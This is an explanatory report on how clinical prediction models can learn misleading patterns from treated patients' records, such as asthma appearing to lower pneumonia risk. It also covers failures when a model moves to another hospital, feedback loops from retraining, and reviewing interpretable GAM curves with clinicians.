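### Models trained on whole records

Some newer systems, called *generative event models*, learn from the whole record instead of a chosen list of features. They treat each measurement, diagnosis and drug order as an item in a sequence and learn to predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word. Training typically minimises log loss again, here called *cross-entropy*. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) observes that these models usually put treatments in the same stream as outcomes. Nothing then marks a drug order as an attempt to change what happens next.

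Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, tested whether such a model captures the effects of treatments. They trained it on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in one Massachusetts health system. To make a prediction, the model generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record and counts how often an event occurs in them. Its average AUC over 19 prediction tasks was 0.836, about the same as the best of 144 conventional configurations (0.834).

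The researchers then wrote drug orders into patients' records and compared the continuations with others in which the tested drugs were forbidden. For patients with high potassium, they tried insulin, which lowers potassium, and potassium chloride, which raises it. The predicted chance that the next potassium reading within four hours would be below the chosen limit rose by 1.8 percentage points with insulin and 1.3 points with potassium chloride. The opposite treatment did not make the predicted result worse in any of the four situations where Lyu and colleagues compared it with a correct one.

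The model had learned something about drugs, though. It reproduced all four side effects the researchers had specified in advance, such as low blood sugar after insulin, and a stomach drug that should have had no effect made almost no difference. Lyu and colleagues point out that doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so confounding by indication distorts those associations less. They suspect the errors come from the records rather than the type of model, because a more conventional method did no better. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, yet after an order for it, TWICE lowered the predicted chance of an adequate pressure by 1.4 points, and a gradient-boosted model (a large set of small decision trees) lowered it by 14.7 points.

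*FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) reports similar problems in a smaller model, based on ten comparisons of drugs and outcomes with 500 patients in each. Four comparisons recovered a known drug effect, such as steroids raising blood sugar. Two matched the expected direction but reflected when doctors prescribe the drugs, such as higher mortality after drugs that support blood pressure. The other four were wrong, including one that showed blood sugar rising after insulin.

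Sainsbury and colleagues also scrambled the order of earlier entries in 200 patients' records. This halved the steroid effect but left the false insulin effect about the same size. They think this suggests that the insulin error is a general bias from the training data and doesn't depend on the individual patient's history. The test included only one false association, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

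The results can be much better when treatment doesn't depend on illness. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used a simulator to create the same population twice, once with prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs and once without. The true effect of starting a drug was a 20.5 mmHg fall in blood pressure, and the model's average error was at most 2.1 mmHg. Real hospital records don't show what would have happened to each patient both with and without treatment.

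These experiments show that models trained on patient records can reproduce confounding by indication. This makes it likely that they also reproduce masking by treatment, but that remains untested because all of the experiments changed a treatment. A test would need to change a fact about the patient, such as a history of asthma, and check whether the predicted risk moved the wrong way.

### Language models used for triage

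Language models might do better, because they also learn from medical text, much of which presumably describes asthma as a danger to someone with a lung infection. That knowledge could outweigh a misleading pattern in hospital data. But if a hospital trained the model further on its own records and outcomes, the knowledge might be lost, because that training would again push the model to match the recorded death rate. No 2025 or 2026 study found for this report tests which of these happens.

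The closest studies look at other weaknesses. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests whether details such as race, insurance or unstable housing affect the urgency levels that ten models assign to children in emergency departments. *DeVisE* (2025) changes how severe a patient's condition is and checks whether the predicted risk of death moves in the expected direction. The same method could test how asthma affects the prediction, by adding it to otherwise identical notes.

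A model that can identify a medical fact won't necessarily use it. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models increasingly long portions of conversations between nurses and patients. The models picked out relevant details from the later parts, but the *surprisal* of the correct urgency level (the log loss for a single case) rose as the conversation continued. Similarly, a model could detect that a patient has asthma and still assign the wrong urgency.

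Language models can sometimes spot an implausible pattern when asked to look for one. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), researchers showed GPT-4 graphs from a pneumonia model like the one Caruana and colleagues built. GPT-4 flagged a fall in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, as contrary to medical expectation. But criticising another model's graph is easier than avoiding the same error in one's own predictions. The asthma story is also so widely told that a language model may have memorised it, so a fair test would need a less famous condition that treatment makes look safer than it is.

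## What happens when the model moves to another hospital or decides who is admitted

A model that associates asthma with lower risk can keep predicting well at the hospital that supplied its data. It goes wrong when the care of asthmatic patients changes, either because the model has moved to a hospital that treats them differently or because doctors are acting on its predictions.

### A second hospital with other habits

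*Transport* means using a model at a place or time other than the one its data came from. Suppose a second hospital sees the same kinds of patients as the first, so the risk of death on the ward is again 16% for patients with asthma and 11% for those without. Its intensive care also prevents 60% of deaths, but its doctors send far fewer asthmatic patients there.

| | Asthmatic patients sent to intensive care | Recorded risk with asthma | Recorded risk without asthma |
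|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Second hospital | 20% | 14.1% | 10.3% |

A model from the first hospital would predict 83 deaths among 1,000 asthmatic patients at the second, but 141 would die. It would also rank asthmatic patients as lower risk than patients without asthma, although their risk at the second hospital is higher. With equal numbers of patients in each group, ranking by asthma alone gave an AUC of 0.53 at the first hospital but would give 0.46 at the second. The ranking is wrong at any hospital that sends fewer than about 59% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care.

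Unlike this change in treatment policy, a change in patient mix causes errors within a group only if the patients differ in something the model doesn't measure. Suppose a third hospital treats patients exactly as the first does, but 30% of its pneumonia patients have asthma instead of 10%. Its overall death rate is slightly lower (9.7% instead of 10.1%), but the predictions of 8.3% for patients with asthma and 10.3% for the others are still correct. If its asthmatic patients came in later and sicker, with a ward risk of 24%, their recorded risk would be 12.5% under the same policy. Recorded risk is r(1 − ep). A new policy changes p, the share sent to intensive care, and sicker patients change r, the ward risk, so death rates alone can't show which of the two has changed.

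Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, give two conditions for safely moving a model that ignores treatment to a new setting. In every subgroup the model distinguishes, about the same proportion of patients must start treatment as in the original data, and the treatment must work about equally well in both places.

### Why models fail elsewhere

The model Homer Warner built in 1961, which Lasko and colleagues call the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, failed on data from elsewhere. They divide the causes of such failures into *experimental* ones, which developers can control, and *inherent* ones, which come from how clinical data arise.

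The experimental causes are overfitting, information leaks, variables that are defined differently at the new site, and using the model to answer the wrong question. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor performance of Epic's sepsis model at another site to that site's more careful definition of sepsis. Even hospitals that share a coding system may use different codes for the same laboratory test.

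One inherent cause is that diet, genes and other causes of disease vary from place to place. The other is what they call site-specific processes, such as local habits in ordering tests. They know of no experiment that shows whether experimental or inherent causes do more to reduce performance, but they expect the inherent ones to explain many failures.

Lasko and colleagues classify the asthma case as a result of asking the wrong question, but that doesn't explain the model's failure at the second invented hospital. Doctors there might ask the same question as doctors at the first, how likely a patient is to die under usual care, and the model would still be wrong because usual care is different there. This failure belongs under site-specific processes.

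### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A model trained on several hospitals' data may learn to recognise where a patient was treated. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept X-rays from an Indiana network for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

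The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Much of the higher figure didn't require reading the X-rays, since simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861.

The networks could easily have done something similar. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough to identify NIH without them. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

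Although the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815, the model was no worse at ranking patients in Indiana than within either of its own hospitals. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure of 0.931 was too high from the start. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

A further experiment gives better evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with a chosen pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

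Ordinary patient data can also reveal which hospital a patient was in. *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity* reports that models could tell which of two hospitals an intensive care patient came from, with an AUC of at least 0.94 for any pair. A model trained on both invented hospitals could likewise learn to predict a risk of 8.3% for asthma patients at one and 14.1% at the other. At a new hospital, its prediction might then depend on which of the two the records resembled.

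### How much accuracy do models lose?

Four recent studies of seriously ill patients give a rough idea of what happens. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths in hospital. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) also predicted deaths among intensive care patients, but used a different type of model. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* concerns patients on continuous dialysis. Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care 6 to 30 hours later.

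| Study | AUC on the original source of data | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pike | 0.87 | 0.82 across 204 hospitals |
| *Variable-aware representation* | 0.88 | 0.81 across many hospitals |
| *Data-driven prediction* | 0.84 | 0.63 at a second hospital |
| Patel and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.49 to 0.55 at one hospital |

The first two studies used the same two collections of records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The event-graph model kept its accuracy on later patients at its original hospital, with an AUC of about 0.90 for both 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. In the dialysis study, a model trained at the second hospital and tested at the first showed the opposite pattern, so some of the fall to 0.63 may only mean that the second hospital's patients were harder to rank.

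The most dramatic failure was in Patel and colleagues' study, where the models, at a cut-off of 50%, identified fewer than 1% of the periods that children spent in intensive care. Their accuracy was still 79%, because children spent most periods on ordinary wards. When the researchers rebuilt the models from the hospital's own records, the AUC rose to between 0.91 and 0.94. The models predicted where doctors would place a child, so differences in admission practice could explain part of the failure, as the researchers suspected. But the sickest children go to intensive care almost everywhere, so these differences alone seem unlikely to explain a fall to the level of guessing. A mismatch between the two sets of data might have contributed.

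Pike's study tested whether what a model learns from staff's measurement habits carries over to other hospitals. Adding features for when and how often staff took measurements raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.876 among later patients at the original institution, but made no clear difference elsewhere (0.819 without them, 0.818 with them). When Pike instead trained models on data from many hospitals, the same features helped at hospitals left out of the training data. They also helped at the original institution, even after Pike cut the training set to the size of the first one. This suggests that the variety of the data mattered, not just the amount. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* also found that models trained on several groups of patients could do better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group.

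Training on data from several hospitals doesn't remove masking by treatment, however. If developers pooled equal numbers of asthmatic patients from the two invented hospitals, a model that didn't include the hospital as an input would estimate their risk at 11.2%. That is too high for the first hospital and too low for the second, and it is well below the 16% risk on the ward.

Simpler models may lose less accuracy when moved to another hospital, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared models on intensive care records from Dresden and an American database. Simple and moderately complex models, including ones that add up a separate curve for each feature, transferred better between the two datasets than the most complex ones. In the event-graph study, though, logistic regression's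 AUC at the other hospitals was 0.08 lower than the more complex model's.

A hospital can also train its own model. According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, three Dutch hospitals use a readmission model trained separately on each hospital's data, because such models often perform poorly at other hospitals. Local training would correct the second invented hospital's prediction from 8.3% to 14.1%. But 14.1% is still the risk for patients who receive current care, so the model would remain unsafe for deciding whom to send home.

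Predicting well at other hospitals doesn't make a model safe for deciding who is admitted. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may rely on medical practices that are common everywhere, and so do well at new hospitals while being of little use to doctors. If every hospital sent 80% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care, the association between asthma and lower risk of death would hold at every hospital tested, and would fail only when someone used it to change those patients' care.

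### When doctors act on the prediction

A triage model can change the treatment policy that made its predictions correct, which van Geloven and colleagues call the *prediction paradox*. Suppose the first invented hospital sends 1,000 asthmatic patients home because the model predicts an 8.3% risk of death. If their risk at home is 25% (also an invented figure), about 250 will die instead of the predicted 83.

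Doctors don't always follow a model's advice, which reduces the harm but makes it harder to detect. If doctors overrule the model for 900 of the 1,000 patients, and the 100 they send home are typical of the group, about 100 patients die, 17 more than under usual care. The group's recorded death rate rises only to 10.0%, still below the 10.3% of patients without asthma, so the model's ranking would still look correct in the records.

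### What retraining does

Hospitals can retrain a model on newer records to keep it up to date. Suppose the invented hospital sends home any group with a predicted risk below 10% and admits the rest, and doctors follow every recommendation. After each round of patients, the hospital retrains the model on that round's records, which include deaths at home.

| Round | Predicted risk with asthma | Care for asthmatic patients | Deaths per 1,000 |
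|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | Usual hospital care | 83 |
| 2 | 8.3% | Sent home | 250 |
| 3 | 25% | Usual hospital care | 83 |
| 4 | 8.3% | Sent home | 250 |

Retraining reverses the association after round 2, so the model appears to be fixed. The hospital then admits asthmatic patients again, its care lowers their death rate, and the next retraining restores the original error. In every round, the new model accurately fits the records it was trained on, but the hospital then uses it to choose care that differs from the care in those records.

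Keeping all the old records slows this cycle but doesn't stop it. After round 2, the average death rate across all asthmatic patients would be 16.7%, so the hospital would admit them. Each further round of hospital care would lower the average, until it fell just below 10% after round 10. In round 11, the hospital would send asthmatic patients home again.

Poor follow-up after discharge could make the error permanent. The pneumonia project's first dataset counted everyone who left hospital as alive. In such records, the 250 patients who died at home would count as survivors, and retraining on them would lower the predicted risk for asthmatic patients to zero.

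ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, based on data from 130,000 critical care admissions, in which retraining damaged models even in less extreme conditions. After a single retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Using one model could also distort the data for another. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the simulated hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. The researchers recommended recording when predictions influence care, since most proposed remedies need that information.

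### Predictions that come true and predictions that look wrong

In the asthma example, deaths at home contradict the prediction. If a hospital instead withholds treatment from patients with a *poor* predicted outcome, their deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A medical centre wants to treat fewer patients, so it treats only those with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiation.

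Suppose, using invented numbers, that when everyone received radiotherapy, six-month survival was 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. Without radiotherapy, survival would still be 60% for the slow-growing group but 25% for the fast-growing group. If patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving it, 15 more of every 100 of them die within six months. Yet if the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

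Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. They analyse a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one. The table gives their results for a treatment that helps every patient.

| Before the model | After the model | Change in AUC | Effect on patients |
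|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Falls | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Falls | Harmful |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Rises | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Rises | Harmful |

In this simple case, the change in AUC depends only on who receives the treatment, so it can't show whether the model helped. Someone monitoring the model also needs to know what care patients received before the model was used. If hospital care counts as the treatment, sending asthmatic patients home belongs in the second row. With equal numbers of patients with and without asthma, the AUC from asthma alone would fall from 0.53 to 0.37.

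*Calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, has a similar problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of patients given a 10% risk die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after release only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration after release could therefore mean the model was useless. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the researchers leave more complicated treatment policies to future work.

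Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Better ECMO equipment might have saved some of them, but the hospital's records would never show it. The asthma error switches back and forth because deaths raise the predicted risk and patients get care again, but in the ECMO example deaths push predicted survival further below the cutoff, so the hospital keeps withholding treatment.

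Good care can make an accurate model appear to fail. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

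For example, suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of developing low blood pressure, the model sends a warning whenever risk is above 30%, and early treatment halves the risk. Only 20% of the group then develop it, so the model seems to have overestimated the danger by a factor of two. This is masking by treatment, caused by the model's own warnings. A model retrained on these outcomes would predict 20% and send no warning, so doctors would stop treating these patients early and the risk would return to 40%.

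### Has anyone been harmed?

None of the papers cited here documents a patient harmed by an asthma-type error in a model that a hospital was using. The pneumonia team decided against using its neural networks on patients, so any asthma error in them harmed nobody. Later warnings about the case are hypothetical. Van Geloven and colleagues write that asthmatic patients would probably do worse than predicted if doctors treated them as outpatients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' cancer patients and Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO patients are imaginary.

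In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that feedback loops in which a model's biased predictions enter its future training data had been reported in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. The later study of retraining described in ACP Internist was a simulation, so it shows only that such loops could occur in hospitals.

The lack of a documented case of harm is weak evidence of safety, because the harm would be hard to recognise. If an asthmatic patient with a predicted risk of 8% dies at home, the death looks like bad luck, since the model predicted about one in twelve such patients would die. The error shows up only when someone compares whole groups of patients, which requires records of deaths outside hospital and of which predictions doctors followed.

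The conditions for such harm exist. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prediction models for ECMO. Every study included only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it.

The cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is the closest to a real case, because American health systems were already using it. The study showed that sick Black patients were less likely to be offered extra help, but it did not measure how much their health suffered as a result.

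## Finding the patterns by reading the model with clinicians

Harm from an asthma-type error would be hard to recognise once a hospital is using the model, so developers need to find such errors beforehand. The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule because its rule learner produced rules that people could read. For their 2015 model, Caruana and colleagues used a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so a clinician can look at each curve and object to it. They also used an extension called GA2M, which includes some pairs of features as well.

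### How the curves add up to a risk

For the 46 features in the pneumonia data, a GAM has the form:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Each x is one of the patient's features, β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients, and each f is a curve that converts a feature's value into points. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A GAM's curves can bend, so it can add risk for both very low and very high temperatures, which a single weight can't do. GA2M adds terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each term as a coloured grid.

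The algorithm builds the curves from shallow regression trees, which divide a feature's range at a few cut points and give each part its own value. Every curve starts flat at zero. The algorithm fits a small tree to the remaining prediction errors, using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of that tree to the feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. The finished curves look like staircases with many small steps, and can include sudden jumps.

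For GA2M, the algorithm next ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and cross-validation determines how many to keep. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, which made 56 terms in total. Finally, the developers shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. They can then remove a curve without raising or lowering predictions overall.

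The baseline in the pneumonia model is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more. If the other curves add nothing, an 86-year-old has a total of −1.85, or a 14% risk. With the fever, the total is at least −0.85 and the risk at least 30%. One point raises the risk by less for a patient at lower risk, for example from 5% to 12% when the total goes from −3 to −2.

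The developers use *bagging* to find out how much each curve depends on which patients happened to be in the data. They draw patients at random from the training data, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fit the whole model to that sample. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times and averaged the curves. Their error bars extend one standard deviation above and below the average. These bars only help to identify patterns that arose by chance, because if asthmatic patients really did die less often in these hospitals, nearly all of the 100 curves would show it.

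### What the 2015 model showed

GA2M had the highest AUC of the paper's five models on the pneumonia test data (0.857), and logistic regression had the lowest (0.843). The GAM without pairs reached 0.854, and LogitBoost (a combination of many small decision trees) reached 0.849. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 451 deaths in the test data, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Comparisons between models are more precise because they use the same patients. The results are good evidence that the readable curves didn't reduce accuracy on these data, and weaker evidence that GA2M was the best of the five.

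Caruana and colleagues report that, besides the asthma effect, the curves showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised. They would remove or edit the model's terms for both if further investigation showed that better care explained the lower risk.

The 2015 paper shows the asthma effect only as a graph. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) gives its size, using a GAM fitted to the same records. In that model, asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient with a 10% risk, the asthma term alone would reduce the prediction to about 8%. All three terms together would reduce it to below 5% if nothing else changed. The model's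 separate term for the number of other illnesses may offset part of this, but three conditions that worry doctors could still make a patient look much safer.

The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a fall above 100. The jump at 67 may be real because the error bars there are fairly narrow, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement could change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care early. They are less sure about the jump at 86, which may be an artefact or may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They think the fall above 100 is probably mild overfitting, because few patients were that old and the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with constant risk.

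The combined term for age and cancer is also surprising at first. The added risk is highest for the youngest adults among patients with cancer, but rises with age among those without it. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects differences between childhood and adult cancers. If they are right, editing the term to match expectations would make the model worse.

### Jumps in risk at round numbers

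Severity scores and treatment guidelines often use round-number cut-offs. For example, two common intensive care scores have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. If treatment starts at such a number, the treated share p in the masking formula r(1 − ep) changes abruptly there, and so does the recorded risk.

Suppose a treatment prevents half of the deaths among patients who receive it. One hospital treats everyone with a creatinine level above 3.5, and another uses that cut-off only as a rough guide. The figures are invented.

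| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk without treatment | Recorded risk, strict cut-off | Share treated, rough guide | Recorded risk, rough guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 18% | 9% | 40% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 22% | 11% | 80% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 26% | 13% | 100% | 13.0% |

At the hospital with the strict cut-off, the recorded risk drops suddenly between levels 3 and 4. At the other hospital, it peaks at 4 and then declines. A model trained on either hospital's records would rank a patient at level 6 as safer than one at level 3, although the patient at level 6 has almost twice the risk without treatment. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and adherence to a cut-off, and the odd shapes in their results were all jumps or reversals like these.

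They found both patterns in the pneumonia data. Risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, and it was lower for patients whose creatinine was above 5, a sign of advanced kidney trouble. GPT-4 had flagged the same kind of drop in risk when reviewing a pneumonia model.

The pneumonia records don't list treatments that could explain these patterns, but MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, does. Lengerich and colleagues compared three versions of MIMIC that span three decades. In all three, risk rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range, but began to fall at 150 mEq/L. In the newest version, which covers 76,540 hospital stays, staff began giving more water and electrolytes at about that level. Risk peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5, while continuous dialysis use rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

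The recorded treatments make this better evidence of masking than the 2015 paper offers for asthma, but not proof. Many patients with very high creatinine may be on long-term dialysis and could have come to intensive care for something less deadly than sudden kidney failure. A drop in risk above a cut-off also doesn't show that earlier treatment would help patients below it, who may have less to gain. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can also create false jumps, and that prospective studies would have to establish whether the cut-offs cause harm.

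Some of the patterns changed over the years. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, but one at 80 remained. The reversal for creatinine grew stronger. A hospital would therefore need to repeat its review when it retrains a model, because new treatments can create new misleading patterns.

### A procedure for reviewing a model

These findings suggest a way for clinicians and data scientists to review a model together. The steps are a proposal, and none of the studies cited here has tested them as a whole.

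1. Before they see the model, clinicians write down whether each feature should raise or lower risk, and roughly by how much. They answer for a stated treatment, such as going home with antibiotics, because a decision about admission depends on that risk.
2. At least two clinicians do this separately. One of them should work where patients arrive, since emergency staff know which patients skip the queue.
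3. A data scientist compares the curves with the written answers and lists every surprise, including effects that are weaker than expected, sudden jumps, and peaks followed by a fall. Lengerich and colleagues have automated the search for jumps and peaks.
4. For each surprise, the clinicians ask what the hospital does differently for these patients.
5. The group classifies the surprise and records its evidence. If it can't agree on a cause, it treats the curve as unsafe for triage until someone has investigated.

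Writing the answers first matters because people can explain almost any pattern once they have seen it. Retirement is a sensible explanation for a jump at 67, but someone would probably have found a sensible explanation for a jump at 62 or 71 too.

| Possible cause | What to ask | Evidence that would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Do these patients get more care, or get it sooner? | They are as ill as others on arrival, and treatment increases where risk falls | Sodium above 150 |
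| Selection | Do doctors admit them with milder illness? | They are less ill than other patients on arrival | A lower admission threshold for asthma |
| Recording | What does a zero or a blank mean, and who enters it? | Values are missing from a normal range, or pile up at one number | Heart rates recorded as zero |
| Chance | How many patients is this part of the curve based on? | Error bars are wide, and the pattern disappears in other data | The fall in risk above age 100 |
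| Real effect | Does the disease itself explain it? | The pattern persists where care is different | Cancer at a young age |

A history of chest pain shows why the group should consider every row. Doctors may examine these patients sooner because they fear a heart attack, which would be a treatment effect, or admit them with milder pneumonia. The pattern could also come from how the history is recorded. Staff usually learn about past chest pain by asking, and a patient who is confused or struggling to breathe may be unable to answer, so the entry may partly indicate that the patient was well enough to talk. To separate these explanations, the group could compare how ill patients with and without the entry were on arrival, how quickly they received antibiotics, and how often staff took the history from a relative.

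### Do people notice faulty models?

In experiments, people often miss visible faults. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had GAM curves, and five had plots from SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the features of a model too complex to read.

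The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three participants noticed that education appeared twice under different names, and one noticed that a single type of employer had three names. On average, they identified 2.5 of the six issues, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

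A follow-up survey of 197 people used the same data and models. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but few voiced any suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness as low. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis on plots of a single feature, and nearly half did not understand it at all.

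Some results were encouraging. Participants who saw GAM curves read their plots more accurately than those who saw SHAP plots, and participants with more machine-learning experience were less willing to release the model. The participants also weren't experts on income, whereas clinicians know a lot about disease. But clinicians are probably less familiar with log odds, which is a reason to have a data scientist in the room and to convert points into percentages.

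Medical knowledge didn't protect clinicians from a biased model in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023). According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and were right about 73% of the time without a model. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

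The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps didn't help them recover, even when the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density. However, these clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time, and a heatmap doesn't show how a feature changes the prediction. A curve showing the predicted probability rising steeply at age 80 might have been easier to challenge. The results are a reason to look for faults before release instead of expecting busy clinicians to catch them at the bedside.

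Warning people about a fault helps only sometimes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to depend on a shortcut such as a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

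| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, explanations lowered their median rating of the faulty model only to the midpoint. People rejected it only when they had both a warning and scores for named concepts. In separate tests that included hand and knee X-rays, highlighting methods tended to mark a hospital tag that the model was not using, which could lead a reviewer to reject a sound model.

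*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to reveal a shortcut nobody knew about in advance, and proposes a way to compare methods in that situation. High-quality studies of clinicians are scarce. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw highlighted images. The last gain was not statistically significant.

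None of these experiments asked clinicians to compare a whole set of GAM curves with expectations they had written down. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in a readable clinical model and randomly assigning reviewers either to write down their expectations first or to go straight to the curves.
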